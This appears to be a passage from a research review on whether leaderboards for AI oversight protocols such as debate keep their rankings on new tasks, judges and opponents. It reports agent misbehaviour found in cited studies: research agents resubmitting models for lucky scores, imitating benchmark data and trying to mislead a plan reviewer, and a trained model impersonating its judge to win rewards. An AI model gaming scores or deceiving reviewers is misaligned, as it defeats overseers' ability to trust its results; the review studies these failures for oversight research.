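Agents did better when they had no access to the test and the score covered several benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five agents look for training methods to correct ten faults in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents submitted trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw a test question. Another model read the agents' code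 and blocked methods that used benchmark data.

The evaluator used three to five benchmarks for each fault. For each benchmark, it calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. It then combined these fractions in a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root, so a method that fails to improve one benchmark scores zero overall even if it improves the others.

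The methods carried over fairly well. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents didn't know about. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They reduced the faults in nearly all of the automated audits, in which another model probes for bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. However, beating an untrained model is a low bar, and these results don't show that the leaderboard ranked the methods correctly.

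Chen and colleagues then tested a narrower score. One team worked on prompt injection, where a model wrongly follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and got its score from a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap, making the model slightly worse on the first and barely changing it on the second. An ordinary average of the three numbers would be about 20%, which looks like moderate progress, while the geometric mean would be zero.

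That was only one team, so they repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, scoring each team on a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods and got scores for 453 of them. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. On the benchmarks each team had not worked on, the winning methods' average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each winning method improved on one unseen benchmark and got worse on the other two.

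A method can also raise its score while making something unmeasured worse. The easiest way to resist jailbreaks is to refuse more requests, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse too many harmless ones. On HarmBench, the rejected methods had closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted ones had closed 28.6%. In a week-long run on a larger model, with ten kinds of harm scored together, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 but failed the same check, and the best one that passed scored 21.6.

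ASD protects an oversight leaderboard against the simplest version of this trade-off, because a judge who distrusts everyone also gives truthful agents low marks. But ASD does not include cost or delay, so an agent could raise the score by adding rounds of debate until the protocol was too slow to use.

These results need not contradict Allouah and Duchi's finding that leaderboards with several scores may wear out faster. A broad test makes narrow tricks less useful, but reporting its results in detail gives designers more information about the test. The evaluator in this study covered several benchmarks and returned the result for each one along with the geometric mean. The methods still carried over, but nobody has tested whether they would have carried over better if the agents had seen only the mean.

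### Lucky scores

Chen and colleagues also had a monitor look for cheating in all 1,601 runs behind their main results, and confirmed it in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In 10, it had made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it had tried to mislead the model that reviewed its plans (some runs involved more than one offence). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, with a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only what the monitor caught. Still, the low rate suggests that keeping the test data away from agents and checking their code removes most opportunities for gaming.

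Chance can mislead even an agent that isn't cheating. MLE-bench tests agents on old Kaggle competitions, where an agent normally chooses its final entry by its own validation score. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which choosing the entry with the best test score instead would have raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of this gap is luck, because the highest of many scores is usually partly lucky, so not all of it is overfitting to the validation data.

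Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that most of the trouble came from unreliable scoring. When their agents split the data and calculated their own scores, they reached an average percentile rank of 56.8 among human contestants after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72 hours, so the extra two days did not improve their rank. In one case, a bug in an agent's scoring code produced perfect validation scores. The team then fixed one split for the whole run, hid its labels and did the scoring outside the agents' reach. With these changes, the agents reached 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72.

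Choosing the final entry on data that played no part in the search made almost no difference, though it would have helped if the agents had been memorising the data that guided their search. The best possible choice would still have gained about 4 percentile points, which isn't comparable with the earlier gap in medals. Hambardzumyan and colleagues add that true overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

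On an oversight leaderboard with a noisy judge and 100 questions, agents would have many chances to mistake a lucky score for a better protocol. Every later version would then build on that error.

Chen and colleagues have some evidence on how far down a leaderboard the order remains meaningful. For two faults, they picked methods from different places on the leaderboard and ran 100 audits on each. Lower audit scores are safer:

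| Place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The leaderboard distinguished poor methods from decent ones, but moving from the middle to the top brought almost no further improvement. On deception, the top method did slightly worse than the middle one, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues treat the pattern as an open question, since four methods per fault are too few to show whether progress stops. The methods may have already gained all they could from the benchmarks, or the small models may already have been about as safe as this training could make them. If oversight protocols followed the same pattern, a leaderboard could help a research group discard the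 worse half of the entries but not choose the best one.

### Gains that reached unfamiliar tasks

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tuning on a varied set of tasks produced gains that carried over to quite different ones. One agent rewrote another's code over eight days, producing 99 new versions. Each version worked on tasks from three areas of AI research, and the system kept a rewrite only if it raised the average score on data that the agent being rewritten had no access to. Seven rewrites passed, and the average rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

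The improved agents then did better than the original on four benchmarks not used in the selection. Some of the largest gains came on one of these, a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks. On a separate set of programming tasks, the agent exploited the score instead of producing a real speed-up in 32% of cases, down from 55%, though nobody had selected for this. The researchers work for Weco AI, the company that built the system.

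The selection score was less reliable for ranking the improved agents than for showing that they had improved. The final version, from step 85, had a higher selection score than the version from step 47, but each did better than the other on two of the four outside benchmarks. Srikanth and colleagues expected some such reversals because the selection score averages over very different tasks.

### Why the results differ

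The studies seem to disagree largely because they tested on different kinds of new data. Bertran and colleagues used fresh examples from the same source, Hambardzumyan and colleagues used fresh data from the same competitions, and neither team found much adaptive overfitting. The failures with prompt injection, jailbreaks and the second weak-to-strong method appeared on different benchmarks or tasks, where a method can fail without having overfitted. The prompt-injection method that closed 70.9% of the gap might well have closed as much of it on new questions from the same benchmark.

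The evidence that a broader score helps is the most direct, because Chen and colleagues used nearly the same system with one benchmark and with several. But a broad score isn't enough. GEPA's 12 tasks covered many subjects, yet GEPA still filled the prompt with lessons about individual tasks, probably because it could read the full record of every attempt. Access to the test also seems important, though the stress test combined it with aggressive instructions.

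The number of submissions has the weakest support as an explanation. The agents in Bertran and colleagues' main experiment submitted up to several hundred times with little sign of harm. In theory, a majority vote over 300 submissions on 5,000 two-answer questions could gain about 8 points, so ordinary search stayed far from the worst case. One reason may be that agents often repeat themselves. In the study of ten faults, 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, and by Mania and colleagues' argument, similar entries leave less room for scores to rise by chance. Wen and colleagues got much better results by starting each agent in a different direction, so teams will probably want more variety, which would weaken this protection.

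Successful methods may not stay simple either. Bertran and colleagues' agents found methods that fit into a few words, and in the weak-to-strong study complexity levelled off while scores kept rising. But in the study of ten faults, the methods became more complicated over time for all ten, and nobody has checked whether the winning methods would still work if compressed to 32 tokens.

Most of these conditions would be unfavourable if agents worked on the 2025 oversight benchmark as it stands, because its questions are public, its runs are unlimited and it has a single judge. An organiser could correct much of this by hiding the questions and adding tasks and judges. Even then, the encouraging results from fresh examples would apply only if the leaderboard had thousands of questions, because no study has shown that agents can search against a hundred without overfitting.

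## Do debate and rival protocols keep their rank on new tasks and models?

A ranking can fail to carry over even without overfitting, because the order of protocols may depend on the tasks, the judge, the debaters or the baseline. Researchers have compared debate with other protocols in more than a dozen studies since 2022. The test has varied between these studies, so together they offer evidence on whether rankings carry over. Debate has nearly always done better than a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time, but its other leads have appeared in some studies and not in others.

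### Stories the judge cannot read

Most early studies used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about stories of several thousand words. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only the passages they quote.

Even on this one source of questions, the result depended on the debaters. In two 2022 experiments with human debaters and only one or two turns of argument, debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which used skilled competitive debaters, human judges were right 84% of the time, significantly more often than with consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate stopped helping.

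Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got language models to debate well by improving their prompts and choosing the most persuasive of several speeches. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a 2024 talk by a researcher who worked on several of these studies, points out a weakness in the comparison with consultancy. Khan and colleagues' model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that is equally likely to believe true and false claims will be right 50% of the time if half the claims are false, however often it believes them.

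Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) therefore used a better-calibrated judge and added new versions of consultancy in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Training debaters on debates between copies of the same model raised the judge's accuracy by about 4 points, while training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such gain. In a preliminary report on the same project, the NYU Alignment Research Group had found that baselines without debate's distinctive features could produce the same improvement, so debate's advantage appeared only in the later experiments.

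### From one task to nine

Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024 whether debate's lead held on other kinds of tasks. In three of their nine tasks, including QuALITY, only the debaters could read an article. In the other six, which covered general knowledge, truthfulness, logic, science, mathematics and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater and consultant in the main experiments, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5.

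Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Its lead over a judge who answered the question alone was less reliable. Debate did better than a judge who couldn't read the article, but worse than one who could. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage or none. Changing the number of turns or giving the judge worked examples made little difference.

These results suggest that much of debate's early success came from showing the judge evidence it could not otherwise see. A leaderboard with only hidden-text questions would have ranked debate well above an unaided judge, but most of that lead would have disappeared on tasks where the judge already had the evidence.

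Debate outperformed consultancy in two studies from 2025. On school mathematics, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found debate slightly ahead of an unaided judge and far ahead of consultancy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after debate than after consultancy, whether they began with mainstream or sceptical beliefs.

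### A consultant who chooses the answer

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate's lead over consultancy comes from studies in which the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. If the consultant instead chooses its own answer and is right 75% of the time, a judge who always trusts it is also right 75% of the time.

The accuracy of the model alone can be hard to beat. In a preliminary experiment in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people difficult two-answer questions and let them consult GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75% of the time, and people who consulted it were right 69% of the time. People who also read a one-turn debate reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model alone. The main experiment gave 106 people 48 questions each on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Research guidance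 written by the model did not help overall. After looking for evidence online, people became more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The judge believed the consultant equally often whether the chosen answer was right or wrong. In the equivalent form of debate, the judge accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected wrong ones much more often. Which protocol is better therefore depends partly on how often the stronger model chooses the wrong answer.

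In 2026 Elasky and Nakasako found that open consultancy usually beat debate. The models wrote their own answers to programming tasks and to ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. GPT-5-nano judged GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3-8B. Debate lost to consultancy in 11 of the 16 combinations of task, model and format, tied in four and won in one. Showing the judge only the proposed answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as debate in nearly every case.

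The main problem was that debate made wrong answers look credible. In one programming format, the judge accepted 30% of wrong answers when it saw no arguments, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both debaters were wrong, the judge seems to have assumed that one of them was right. Debate experiments in which one side always defends the correct answer can't reveal this weakness.

Faulty tasks also had a large effect. Of the programming benchmark's 1,140 original tasks, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing the benchmark raised the judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 points, more than most differences between protocols in these studies.

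### The same team gets the opposite result

A few months later, Elasky, Nakasako and Naman Goyal published *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, in which debate often beat open consultancy. They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the earlier set. One model proposed an answer, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. The judge was scored on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct answers and identifying wrong ones.

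| Debater and judge | Task | Debate's lead over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | ARC-AGI-2 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

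We can't say what reversed the earlier result, because the team had changed the tasks, models, format and metric. They separately tested simpler instructions for the judge, which cut the lead over consultancy with the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3. Much of the original lead came from instructions that made the judge too sceptical under consultancy, so it rejected many correct answers. Rewording the baseline's instructions therefore changed the gap about as much as many changes of protocol would.

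### Changing the judge

The two pairs that gained nothing from debate had judges that often failed to check the critic's claims. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the rate at which gpt-oss-20B did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% under debate. For the three judges that benefited, the rate was at least 91% under debate.

In one of the failures, a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero, and the critic correctly pointed this out. The judge confidently rejected the objection, wrongly claiming that the code had a special case for zero. Since the critic was already right, a better critic probably wouldn't have helped.

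*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) also finds that the judge's ability matters more than the debaters'. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, judges did better as their general ability increased, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them.

People and models can also respond differently to the same debates. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known technologies and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides. They recruited 507 people as judges across five experiments, and about half began with a false general belief about the technology. People's accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while after consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. This supports debate, but the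 debate group started lower and had more room to improve. With about a hundred people in each experiment, the 9-point difference in final accuracy could also be due to chance.

Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered the small Gemma-3-4B's from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both debate and consultancy, with nearly the same score under each.

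Carro and colleagues also instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to begin with a true or a false general belief, and which protocol did better depended on the belief. Judges given the true belief were right 93% of the time after debate and 75% after consultancy, while those given the false belief were right 8% of the time after debate and 21% after consultancy. On these figures, consultancy would rank first if fewer than about 41% of the judges started with the true belief. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* included a warning in 2023 that its result might not extend to judges with strong opinions.

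A similar reversal appears outside oversight research. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havránek and Iršová, 2026) covered 44 economics papers, whose authors ranked three AI-written reports on their own work. They preferred the report a model had written in a single pass. When Gemini judged the reports instead, it ranked one from a multi-agent workshop first.

An organiser who replaces human judges with a model to save money may therefore get a different ranking. A model judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets in which experts have marked correct and flawed solutions, usually noting the location or nature of each error. The 1,266 reliable items on Python programs include arguments that correctly call a program wrong but misidentify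 the bug. The study doesn't compare protocols, but researchers could use its data to check whether a debate had pointed the judge to the real error. Recchia also co-authored *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026).

### Stronger debaters and extra rounds

Making the debaters more persuasive can also change which protocol ranks higher. Elasky and Nakasako let each debater write four speeches and used the highest-scoring one. On ARC-AGI with a single proposed answer, this raised accuracy in GPT-5-mini's debates from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. This was debate's only win in the study's 16 combinations. On the programming tasks, the same change helped consultancy slightly more than it helped debate.

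Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied stronger selection of this kind. Its experiments measured whether the answers improved, because developers who train a model through debate mainly want better answers. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, scored the results, and the software favoured the solutions the judge found most convincing. The main experiments covered only 28 questions because each question cost about $500.

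On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered their accuracy, even as the judge became more convinced. Adding a critic reversed this, and adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further. A rebuttal also helped on ARC-AGI puzzles, but on formal proofs in Lean it made the chosen proofs less accurate, and giving the model more time to think worked better than debate.

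Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model through debate in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, a critic argued that the solutions were wrong, and a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decided the reward. In the baseline, the judge read the solution without criticism, and the model soon learned to win rewards for wrong answers, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge.

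Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% with the baseline. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak with debate but fell with the baseline. Debate took longer to peak, so a comparison early in training might have favoured the baseline.

Whether a rebuttal helped depended on the judge. With the normal judge, letting the solver answer the critic made no difference. When the judge could not reason privately and had to answer in fifty words or fewer, debate with a rebuttal did best, followed by debate without one and then the baseline.

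The two studies disagree about whether the critic needs to improve too. Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic worked about as well as one selected for persuasiveness. In Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' preliminary experiments, debate with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, and sometimes worse. They had to train the critic alongside the solver and limit the length of the critic's speeches. Without the limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long attacks that convinced the judge. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its selection for persuasiveness may have been too weak to show the benefit of a better critic.

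### Which orderings survived

The table compares these results by what changed. "Assigned consultancy" means that the experimenter chooses the consultant's answer.

| Ordering | New task | New judge | Stronger debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate above assigned consultancy | Held on all nine tasks in 2024, and on COVID-19 claims | Held for people; no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 4, and reversed when it began with a false belief | Held; training improved results for debate only |
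| Debate above open consultancy | Mostly reversed in the first programming and puzzle study; held for some pairs in the second | Held for three pairs of models, disappeared for two | One loss became a win on ARC-AGI |
| Debate above a judge answering alone | Held with hidden text; small or absent without it | Held for GPT-5.2, reversed for Gemma-3-4B | Stronger debaters made judges more accurate |
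| Debate above a judge who sees only the proposed answer | Reversed on programming, tied at best on ARC-AGI | Debate's lead in training lasted with a weaker judge | Debate won after training on mathematics |
| Debate with a rebuttal above a single critique | Held on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, reversed on Lean proofs | Held for a weakened judge, disappeared for the normal one | No clear evidence |

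Only debate's lead over assigned consultancy, the weakest baseline, has held up across most changes of task and model. A company that already uses a model to grade answers would learn more from comparing debate with a judge who sees only the proposed answer. Against that baseline, debate did badly in Elasky and Nakasako's first study but well when used in training. The first study measured the accuracy of the judge's verdicts, while the training study measured the accuracy of the trained model's answers. A protocol could help with training without being the best way to grade a fixed set of answers.

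Many entries in the table compare studies that changed several things at once. The most reliable entries compare results within a single study, such as the result for rebuttals with a weakened judge, where the questions and debaters stayed the same.

### Separating a changed task from an overfitted one

None of these reversals shows that anyone overfitted a test set. Debate may have lost its lead on tasks without hidden text because the judge no longer needed the debaters' quotations. That would be distribution shift, and it would happen even if Khan and colleagues had written their prompts without looking at any scores.

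QuALITY is the main question source that several teams reused. Kenton and colleagues also based many of their prompts on those of Khan and colleagues, so any overfitting to QuALITY could have spread between teams. Kenton and colleagues still found that debate beat an unaided judge on average across QuALITY and two other hidden-text tasks. This is mildly reassuring, but the average could hide a drop on the two new tasks.

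A few studies have partly tested whether their results hold on new questions. Arcadia Alignment first compared protocols on questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually got wrong, then on 30 questions chosen at random from those it sometimes got right, and found the same general pattern. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues randomly divided their mathematics problems in half, trained on one half and found debate ahead on the other. This shows that debate's lead wasn't limited to the training questions, but it doesn't rule out overfitting through the researchers' choices of settings.

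Fresh questions can also help rule out contamination. Elasky and colleagues noticed that models often reached correct answers to mathematics problems through nonsensical steps, perhaps because they had memorised the answers. The team saw the same behaviour on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which made memorisation a less likely explanation.

To measure adaptive overfitting on an oversight leaderboard, an organiser would need old and fresh questions from the same source, scored with the same protocols, judge and debaters. If the original questions had wrong answers written by a model, the same model would have to write the new ones. For protocols A and B, the quantity of interest is

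(A's score − B's score on old questions) − (A's score − B's score on fresh questions)

If A leads by 6 points on the old questions and 1 point on the fresh ones, the result is the 5 points of A's lead that didn't carry over. If the fresh questions are slightly harder for both protocols, or both designers have overfitted equally, the effects cancel out, so the result measures damage to the ranking but not to the scores. The organiser could then run the same protocols on a different task or with a different judge, and attribute any further change to distribution shift.

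The experiment would need about 3,500 old questions and 3,500 fresh ones to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that A and B are about equally accurate but reach different verdicts on a fifth of the questions, close to the rate at which debate changed the judge's verdicts in Elasky and Nakasako's first study. With 120 old and 120 fresh questions, matching the number of puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 experiments, the effect would have to be about 16 points to have the same chance of being detected. That is as large as debate's lead in those experiments.

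## Why a fixed set of opponents is a different problem from a fixed set of questions

An organiser can check for overfitting to questions by drawing fresh ones from the same source, but there is no such source of fresh deceivers. Questions stay the same whichever protocol the judge uses, while a real deceiver can choose its strategy after seeing the protocol. Suppose a protocol requires the judge to check every quotation, and all the deceivers in the pool misquote. The protocol will score well, but a deceiver that knew about the check could quote accurately and leave out the passages that undermine its case.

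### Best responses and exploitability

In game theory, the best response to a strategy is whatever does best against it. For an oversight protocol, this is the deceiver that fools the judge most often. The exploitability of a strategy is how much it loses to its best response. In a symmetric game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it is

exploitability(s) = − min u(s, o), taken over every possible opponent o,

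where u(s, o) is the average payoff of strategy s against opponent o. A leaderboard usually reports the mean of u over a few chosen opponents instead, and the two measures can rank entries in opposite orders.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors leaderboard gives 1 point for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Three of the five opponents in its pool always play scissors, one always plays rock and one always plays paper.

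| Entry | Average against the pool | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Rock half the time, paper and scissors a quarter each | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Each a third of the time | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The top entry, always rock, is also the easiest to beat, because an opponent who knew its strategy would play paper every time. It leads only because so many of the opponents in the pool play scissors. Playing more games against the same five opponents would only measure the 0.40 more precisely. Ranking entries by their worst result in the pool would help here, but only because the pool includes a paper player, without which always rock would never lose a game.

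The same conflict appears in Leduc poker, which has a six-card deck and is small enough for software to calculate best responses. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) compares new training methods with an older one. Agents trained with the new methods won more against a fixed set of computer players, but the older method eventually produced less exploitable agents. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that their agents had learned to recognise and punish weak opponents' mistakes. A leaderboard with fixed opponents would reward that skill even in agents that a stronger opponent could exploit.

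### More questions cannot repair a small pool

A small pool gives unreliable scores even if its deceivers are a random sample. Suppose that changing the deceiver shifts a protocol's score by an amount with standard deviation s_o, and changing the question shifts it by an amount with standard deviation s_q. If the protocol faces m opponents on the same n questions, the variance of the error in its average score is roughly

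s_o²/m + s_q²/n

This leaves out a smaller term for chance in each pairing of opponent and question. More questions shrink only the second part. If s_o is 8 points and the pool has five opponents, the first part alone gives an error of 8/√5, or about 3.6 points, however many questions the organiser adds.

The table gives the standard error in points. s_o is still 8, and s_q is 40, which is about right for a judge whose verdicts are correct 80% of the time.

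| Questions | 5 opponents | 20 opponents | 64 opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 5,000 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| No limit | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.0 |

With five opponents, increasing the number of questions from 1,000 to 5,000 barely helps. The organiser would do much better to spend the money on more opponents.

Five opponents may be plenty for a ranking if each deceiver lowers every protocol's score by the same amount. But if the gap between two protocols varies from one deceiver to another, with an illustrative standard deviation of 8 points, the choice of opponents alone could give one protocol a lead of up to 7 points at the usual 95% level.

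Similar opponents also reduce the error less than distinct ones do. If the calculator made no difference to how the agents in the 2025 oversight benchmark deceived the judge, its five set-ups would be equivalent to three opponents, two of them counted twice. The error in this example would then rise from 3.6 points to 4.8. All of these figures are optimistic because they treat opponents as random draws, and a deceiver that chooses its strategy to beat the protocol is not one.

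### How the pool can choose the winner

The choice of opponents matters most when entries beat each other in a cycle. Elo ratings, the usual way to rank chess and Go players, assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample from Go. One version of AlphaGo beat another in 70% of games. The second version always beat a rival program, Zen, but Zen beat the first version in 60% of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong winner in two of these three pairings.

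When players beat each other in a cycle, adding a copy of one of them can change who comes first. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 99% of the time, so all three have the same average score. If a second copy of C joins the pool, B comes first and A comes last, because B beats both copies and A loses to both. On an oversight leaderboard, two deceivers that run the same model with nearly the same prompt could have this effect.

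Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging, which finds a mix of players that no other mix can beat on average and scores everyone against it. Two copies of C share the weight that one C would have had, so adding a copy doesn't change the scores. But small changes in the results can change the weights sharply, and users can't give important opponents extra weight. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the final scores may depend on just a few tasks. Nash averaging would stop near-identical deceivers from deciding a ranking, but it can't account for a deceiver that isn't in the pool.

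Even with cycles, a ranking can still separate strong players from weak ones. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that real games have both a general scale of skill and cycles among players at each level. *JiangJun* (2023) finds this pattern in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess), with the strongest cycles at middle ratings. If oversight protocols follow the same pattern, a new pool of opponents would rarely lift a poor protocol above a good one, but it could easily reorder protocols of similar quality, and the contenders for first place are usually similar in quality.

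### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two computer tournaments in which programs played the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the first tournament, the programs played 200 rounds against each opponent, and the one with the most points overall won. The famous winner of both tournaments was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

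*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) shows how much this result depended on the other entries. The top eight programs never defected first, so they scored almost the same against one another. Two lower-ranked programs, Downing and Graaskamp, largely determined the order of these eight. Against Downing, tit for tat scored 597 points, while six of the other seven scored between 158 and 309. If we remove these two opponents from the published score table, tit for tat drops from first to eighth.

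Tit for tat also won the second tournament, which had 63 programs. The entrants knew it had won the first, and many had written programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) restored the surviving code and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Chance played some part in the original result, but tit for tat was the strongest program in that pool.

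Small changes to this larger pool made little difference. When Knight and colleagues added between one and four newer programs, tit for tat still won 61% to 85% of the time. But when they entered all 272 programs available to them, the best of the original entries, Borufsen's program, came 16th. In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tit for tat didn't win once in 50,000 repetitions of a tournament with 176 programs.

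The new leaders may also owe their position to the pool. Many of them were developed with machine learning, and Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) note in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* that developers trained such programs against a set of 170 strategies, many of which were probably in the large tournaments too. Glynatsi and colleagues ran 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies and found no strategy that did well under all conditions.

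In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can gain by cooperating, unlike in a contest between a judge and a deceiver. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent in a match, and it would have come last in the first tournament if Axelrod had ranked strategies by wins. So these tournaments are better evidence about how rankings depend on the pool of opponents than about how easily a strategy can be exploited.

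### Fitting to a partner

Agents can also become too closely fitted to whoever they trained with. Lanctot and colleagues measure this with joint policy correlation. They train two agents together, repeat the training several times with different random seeds, and then pair agents from different runs. If D is the average reward of agents that trained together and O is the average for the new pairs, the loss is

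(D − O) / D

In a game of laser tag, agents earned less reward with new partners than with the partners they had trained with, even though the new partners had been trained by the same method on the same map and differed only in random seed. The average reward fell from 30.44 to 20.03 on the smallest map, a loss of 34%. The losses were 63% and 72% on two larger maps, where agents could see less of their surroundings.

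The loss was below 3% in two other games, collecting apples and walking to a destination, presumably because those agents hardly needed to respond to each other. The measure adds both players' rewards together, so a loss doesn't show which player did worse.

An organiser could adapt this test to oversight by tuning several copies of a protocol, each against its own trained deceiver, and then swapping the deceivers. The protocol's score would replace the players' combined reward. If the score fell sharply after the swap, that would mean the designers had fitted each copy to one deceiver's habits, even though all the deceivers had the same training.

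Partners who share an agent's goal can cause the same problem. In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) trained three agents to cover three landmarks, and the agents succeeded in 48% of episodes. Each agent had developed a favourite landmark. The researchers then paired one agent with two simple partners that always went to the same places. The agent succeeded 65% to 78% of the time when the landmark left free was its favourite, but only 2% or 3% when it was its least favourite.

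### Results against unseen opponents

The experiment most like an oversight leaderboard comes from Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*. A language model repeatedly rewrote the code for a team of three boats playing capture the flag, using scores against known opponents as feedback. Li and colleagues compared their own system, FAMOU, with two others, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. They ran each system three times for 400 rounds, then tested the results against five opponents used during development and five held back. These are the win rates with the stronger of the two language models they tried:

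| System | Seen opponents | Unseen opponents |
|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% |

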